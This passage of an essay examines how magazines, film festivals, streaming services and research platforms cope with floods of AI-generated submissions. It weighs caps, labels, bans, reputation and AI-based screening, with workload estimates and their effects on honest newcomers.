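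*Clarkesworld* used to offer international authors another way to submit, through short periods when it took work in other languages. These went very well, but Clarke has put them on hold because of the time he spends dealing with AI. His fear for international authors has therefore partly come true at his own magazine. It has otherwise survived, and turned 20 in October 2026, having published 241 issues, according to *20 years of trials and tribulations* (Liptak, 2026).

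### Reading hours per accepted story

Each issue contains six to eight original stories, according to Chill Subs, a directory of magazines for writers. At seven a month, the magazine would accept 84 stories a year, or about one submission in 176.

Clarke has not published reading times, so the workload estimates here rest on assumptions. They allow 90 minutes for each second-round story, enough for three full readings. First-round readers can often stop after a page or two, and the table gives estimates for averages of two, five and ten minutes per submission.

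| Minutes per first-round submission | First round, hours a year | Both rounds, hours a year | Hours per accepted story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 494 | 762 | 9 |
| 5 | 1,234 | 1,502 | 18 |
| 10 | 2,468 | 2,736 | 33 |

At five minutes each, the 130 additional suspicious stories a month take 130 hours a year to read, or about an hour and a half per accepted story. If *Clarkesworld* still received 500 banned stories a month, as in early 2023, and each took five minutes, they would add 500 hours a year, or about six hours per accepted story. Clarke reads the suspicious queue alone, so the banned stories would take him nearly ten hours a week on top of editing the magazine, though a staff of readers could absorb that work.

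Research journals also have a problem with too much content. In *More Versus Better* (2026), the editors of the management journal *Organization Science* report a growing number of low-quality submissions written with AI help. They reject most of these, many at the first screening, but handling them is still a heavy burden on volunteer editors and reviewers.

### Runway's film festival

Runway, which makes one of the video generators used to make Neural Viz, has held a festival of short films made with AI every year since 2023. The entry counts below come from Tech Brew (2024) and Tech Brew (2025).

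| Year | Entries | Finalists | Grand Prix winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 300 | – | Riccardo Fusetti, *Generation* |
| 2024 | about 3,000 | 10 | Daniel Antebi, *Get Me Out* |
| 2025 | more than 6,000 | 10 | Jacob Adler, *Total Pixel Space* |
| 2026 | – | 10 prize-winners | Robert Gaudette, *A Face Only a Mother Could Love* |

Supporters can point to a twentyfold rise in entries in two years, but the number of finalists stayed at ten. An entrant's chance of becoming a finalist therefore fell from about one in 300 in 2024 to less than one in 600 in 2025. If every 2025 entry had run only three minutes, the minimum under the 2026 rules, watching them all would have taken 300 hours, or 30 hours per finalist.

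Two of the four winners fit the case for access fairly well. Adler's film is about how many digital images could exist and how many of them would be noise. He told Fortune (2025) that he had tried to express the idea in other media and "it just failed". Gaudette, a Canadian, worked for a nonprofit before he became a film-maker, according to *CLOWD MASTERS*, an episode of the podcast RealmIQ: SESSIONS. It is unclear from these accounts how much film-making either man had done before. Antebi, by contrast, had already directed a feature film, *God's Time*.

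Some film-makers have also been selected more than once. The short-film curators at Short of the Week noted that Fusetti was a finalist again in 2025. Léo Cannone, an earlier prize-winner, won another prize in 2026. Ricardo Villavicencio shared third place in 2025 and won the design award a year later. With thousands of entries and ten places, the same people would rarely be selected twice by luck. The juries must be responding to something these film-makers bring, which could be skill or a name that jurors recognize, so entrants' chances are not equal even though the AI tool is open to everyone.

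The juries are not entirely independent. Runway's *AIF 2026* (2026) lists nine jurors, six of whom work for organizations it also names as festival partners. These include Adobe, Nvidia and Runway itself, whose chief executive was on the panel. The companies gain if AI films look good, though they have no obvious reason to prefer one AI film to another. The prizes are therefore reasonable evidence of which entries were best, but poor evidence of how the best would compare with films made without AI.

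According to The Decoder, the Reply AI Film Festival in Venice drew more than 1,000 entries from 59 countries in its first year, 2024. The entrants included amateurs, directors and visual-effects artists, and the jury chose the winners from 12 finalists. In 2026 the IndieWire reporter Brian Welk sat on the jury and watched six hours of entries. gen-ai.news' *What I Learned Watching Six Hours of Gen-AI Short Films* (2026) reports that he noticed the same visual styles recurring in unrelated films because he saw them back to back. Many were dreamlike, which may suit the software's strengths and hide its weaknesses. He also thought the storytelling lagged behind the technique.

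Contests like these give newcomers a place where judges won't reject them for using AI, but other festivals are starting to exclude AI films. From 2027, the Manchester Animation Festival will not accept generative AI films, according to Indie Shorts Mag's *Manchester Animation Festival Bans Generative AI Films for 2027* (2026).

### What each remedy does to an honest newcomer

Editors and platforms have tried many other ways to cope with too much material. The table compares how each affects people who flood the system and beginners who make a few works with AI and admit it.

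| Remedy | Example | People who flood the system | Honest newcomer using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per person | Amazon, Suno | Need more accounts | Hardly notices |
| Limit on total submissions | *Strange Horizons* | Can fill the places first | Has to be quick |
| Label | Deezer | Lose some listeners | Loses some listeners |
| No recommendations | Deezer | Can still fake plays | Has to bring an audience |
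| Filter that users switch on | Deezer | Little effect on faked plays | Loses listeners who would mostly have skipped the song |
| Deletion | Deezer | Lose fraudulent and unplayed tracks | May lose songs that nobody has found |
| Ban | *Clarkesworld*, Manchester | Need to avoid being caught | Can't take part |

Limits per person burden beginners the least. In 2023, Amazon began by limiting each person to three new titles a day, or more than a thousand a year. Its current limit of two per format a week is far stricter, but few first-time authors will reach it. Suno's monthly download limits work the same way.

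Limits on how much each person can submit only help if a few people cause most of the glut. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two papers a month in October 2026, which has sharpened the debate over low-quality research. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

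Capping the total number of submissions controls the workload. Strange Horizons, another speculative fiction magazine, took 1,000 submissions in its general period in 2025, then closed until its readers had caught up. Two other periods, one for longer stories and one for Indigenous authors, had caps of 300 and 500. The magazine urged authors to submit promptly, which is easier for someone using an AI generator than for a beginner revising a story after work.

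Deezer has labeled more than 14 million albums as AI-generated and keeps the tracks out of its recommendations. According to Wendel, the switch it announced in October will also remove AI-generated tracks, albums and "the related artists" from search results for users who turn it on. If "related artists" includes anyone with even one AI-generated track, a musician who releases one track made with Suno could disappear from those searches, along with years of work made without AI.

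Most newcomers will lose fewer listeners to the switch that filters out AI songs than to the rule that keeps them out of recommendations. Streaming users who want a filter are probably much the same people who say they would skip AI songs anyway. The rule also hides these songs from the majority who told Ipsos they would try one out of curiosity.

In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for several months, as Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*. This makes its rule against recommending AI songs harsher, because a song that isn't recommended gets few plays and can then be deleted for lack of them. A maker with a few loyal friends can presumably get enough plays to keep a song on the platform. Human musicians whose songs go unplayed face deletion as well, though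 Deezer's recommendations at least give them a chance of being heard first.

Suno can act earlier than any streaming service because it knows which recordings it made. TechRadar reported that, besides limiting downloads, Suno is adding watermarks, which are hidden signals in the audio, and fingerprinting, which matches a recording against a database of others. Like Deezer's detection software, a watermark doesn't distinguish honest users' songs from dishonest users' songs or show whether a person wrote the lyrics.

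### Origin, quality or reputation

All these rules involve a choice about what to sort by. Sorting by origin, meaning whether AI made the work, is by far the cheapest option for a large platform. Deezer receives about 180,000 tracks on a busy day, and its software sorts them without human listeners. Hearing each track once, at three and a half minutes, would take 10,500 hours, or more than 1,300 people working eight-hour shifts. Even 30 seconds per track would require 188 people.

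Sorting by origin also excludes the people the tools let in, such as Jones. With text, it also risks excluding writers who never used AI. If software wrongly flagged one human-written story in 100, and people wrote all of *Clarkesworld*'s 14,805 submissions, it would flag 148 stories a year, nearly as many as reach the second round. This risk is why Clarke checks every suspicious story himself.

Judging AI stories on their merits would be fairer, and many people have told Clarke to do so. He replies that the stories are nowhere near good enough, and that he does not publish romances or mysteries either, but their authors respect his time by not sending them. The comparison with genres is reasonable, since a magazine may choose what it prints. The claim about quality is a reason to reject the AI stories he has seen, and it will weaken if the tools improve. But judging a story takes the same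 time whether it took five months or five minutes to write, so people who produce stories quickly can use up editors' hours with almost no effort. The stock-image marketplace could review everything because its staff judged pictures and it earned money from each sale.

Sorting by reputation takes editors the least time. The publisher of Wild House Publishing (2026), a small press, describes magazines closing indefinitely after 2023 and editors turning to writers they already trusted. This keeps out AI spam, but also every unknown writer, whether or not they use AI. Reputation can also be faked. *GenAI is like a magnet for poor decision-making* (Felapton, 2026) describes how the journal *Daedalus* knowingly published an AI-generated story about Alan Turing's last hours in its fall 2026 issue, with an invented author biography that mentioned *Clarkesworld* and two other magazines. A spammer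 could write the same biography to get past an editor, though *Daedalus* was not trying to do that.

Editors can select work by how it was made or by its author's reputation, and each method can partly replace the other. Critics and supporters both tend to overlook this. Clarke accepts the extra work because he wants new and lesser-known writers to be able to get into the magazine. His ban on AI helps keep submissions open to them, partly by excluding newcomers who use it. Without the ban, he might have to rely on authors he already knows.

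*Strange Horizons* has depended on trust. Its editors ask writers to say whether they belong to the group that a special issue is for, and have never asked for proof. They wrote in the magazine that they also understand writers' fear that an editor could mistake a simulation for a person, prefer it, and cut off the development of new writers.

A ban also gives people who use AI a reason to hide it. A beginner who tells *Clarkesworld* that she used AI gets an automatic rejection, but if she lies, somebody may read her story. Editors who want honesty could set up a separate queue for declared AI work and promise to read a fixed number of submissions from it, drawn at random. Honest newcomers would then have a small chance of being read, and the editors would know in advance how many hours the reading would take.

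### Can AI do the sorting?

*Art or Artifice?* (2024), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and colleagues, tested whether language models can judge the quality of fiction, which could save editors reading time. Ten experienced creative writers assessed 48 stories, some by professional authors and others by language models, using 14 yes-or-no tests of craft. The models' stories passed far fewer tests. When language models assessed the stories, no model's assessments correlated positively with the experts'.

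*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) tested newer models on 4,729 human judgments of writing quality. Most models barely beat guessing. One that the researchers trained for the task was right 74 percent of the time, about as often as Goldberg and Lam's software was in predicting which stock images would sell. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since, and may now judge writing much better.

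An accuracy of 74 percent is less useful than it sounds when almost all submissions are unsuitable. If a judge this accurate scored all 14,805 submissions to *Clarkesworld* and the editors discarded the lower-scoring half without reading it, they would save more than 600 hours, at five minutes per story. They would also lose about 18 percent of the suitable stories, or roughly 30 of the 179 that would have reached the second round. The estimate of lost stories assumes that the scores for suitable and unsuitable stories both follow bell curves of the same width.

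Human first readers miss good stories too, and nobody has measured how many. A tired reader on the fortieth story of the evening might do worse than 74 percent. But human editors at different magazines make different mistakes, so if five editors each have an even chance of overlooking a story, all five will overlook it only about 3 percent of the time. If the five magazines use the same model, they could all turn down a story that it misjudges, and writers whose work doesn't resemble what the model rates highly are the most likely to suffer.

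Models may also be biased toward AI work. In the experiment by Rondini and colleagues, GPT-4o rated AI drawings based on a human idea as highly as artists' drawings, but people did not. A magazine that used a model to screen out AI stories could end up publishing more of them. Writers could also run their drafts through the same model and revise them until they passed, which is easiest for people who generate drafts automatically. Clarke keeps his own checks secret to prevent this.

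Software is safer when it decides only the order in which people read. A magazine could read the highest-scoring stories first and still reach the rest, so a mistake would delay a writer's story by a few weeks instead of getting it rejected. *Clarkesworld*'s separate queue already works this way, though it sorts by signs of AI instead of quality, and Clarke makes the final decision on every story in it. The queue saves no reading time, and Clarke says it was never meant to. It is meant to stop surges of generated stories from delaying everyone else's.
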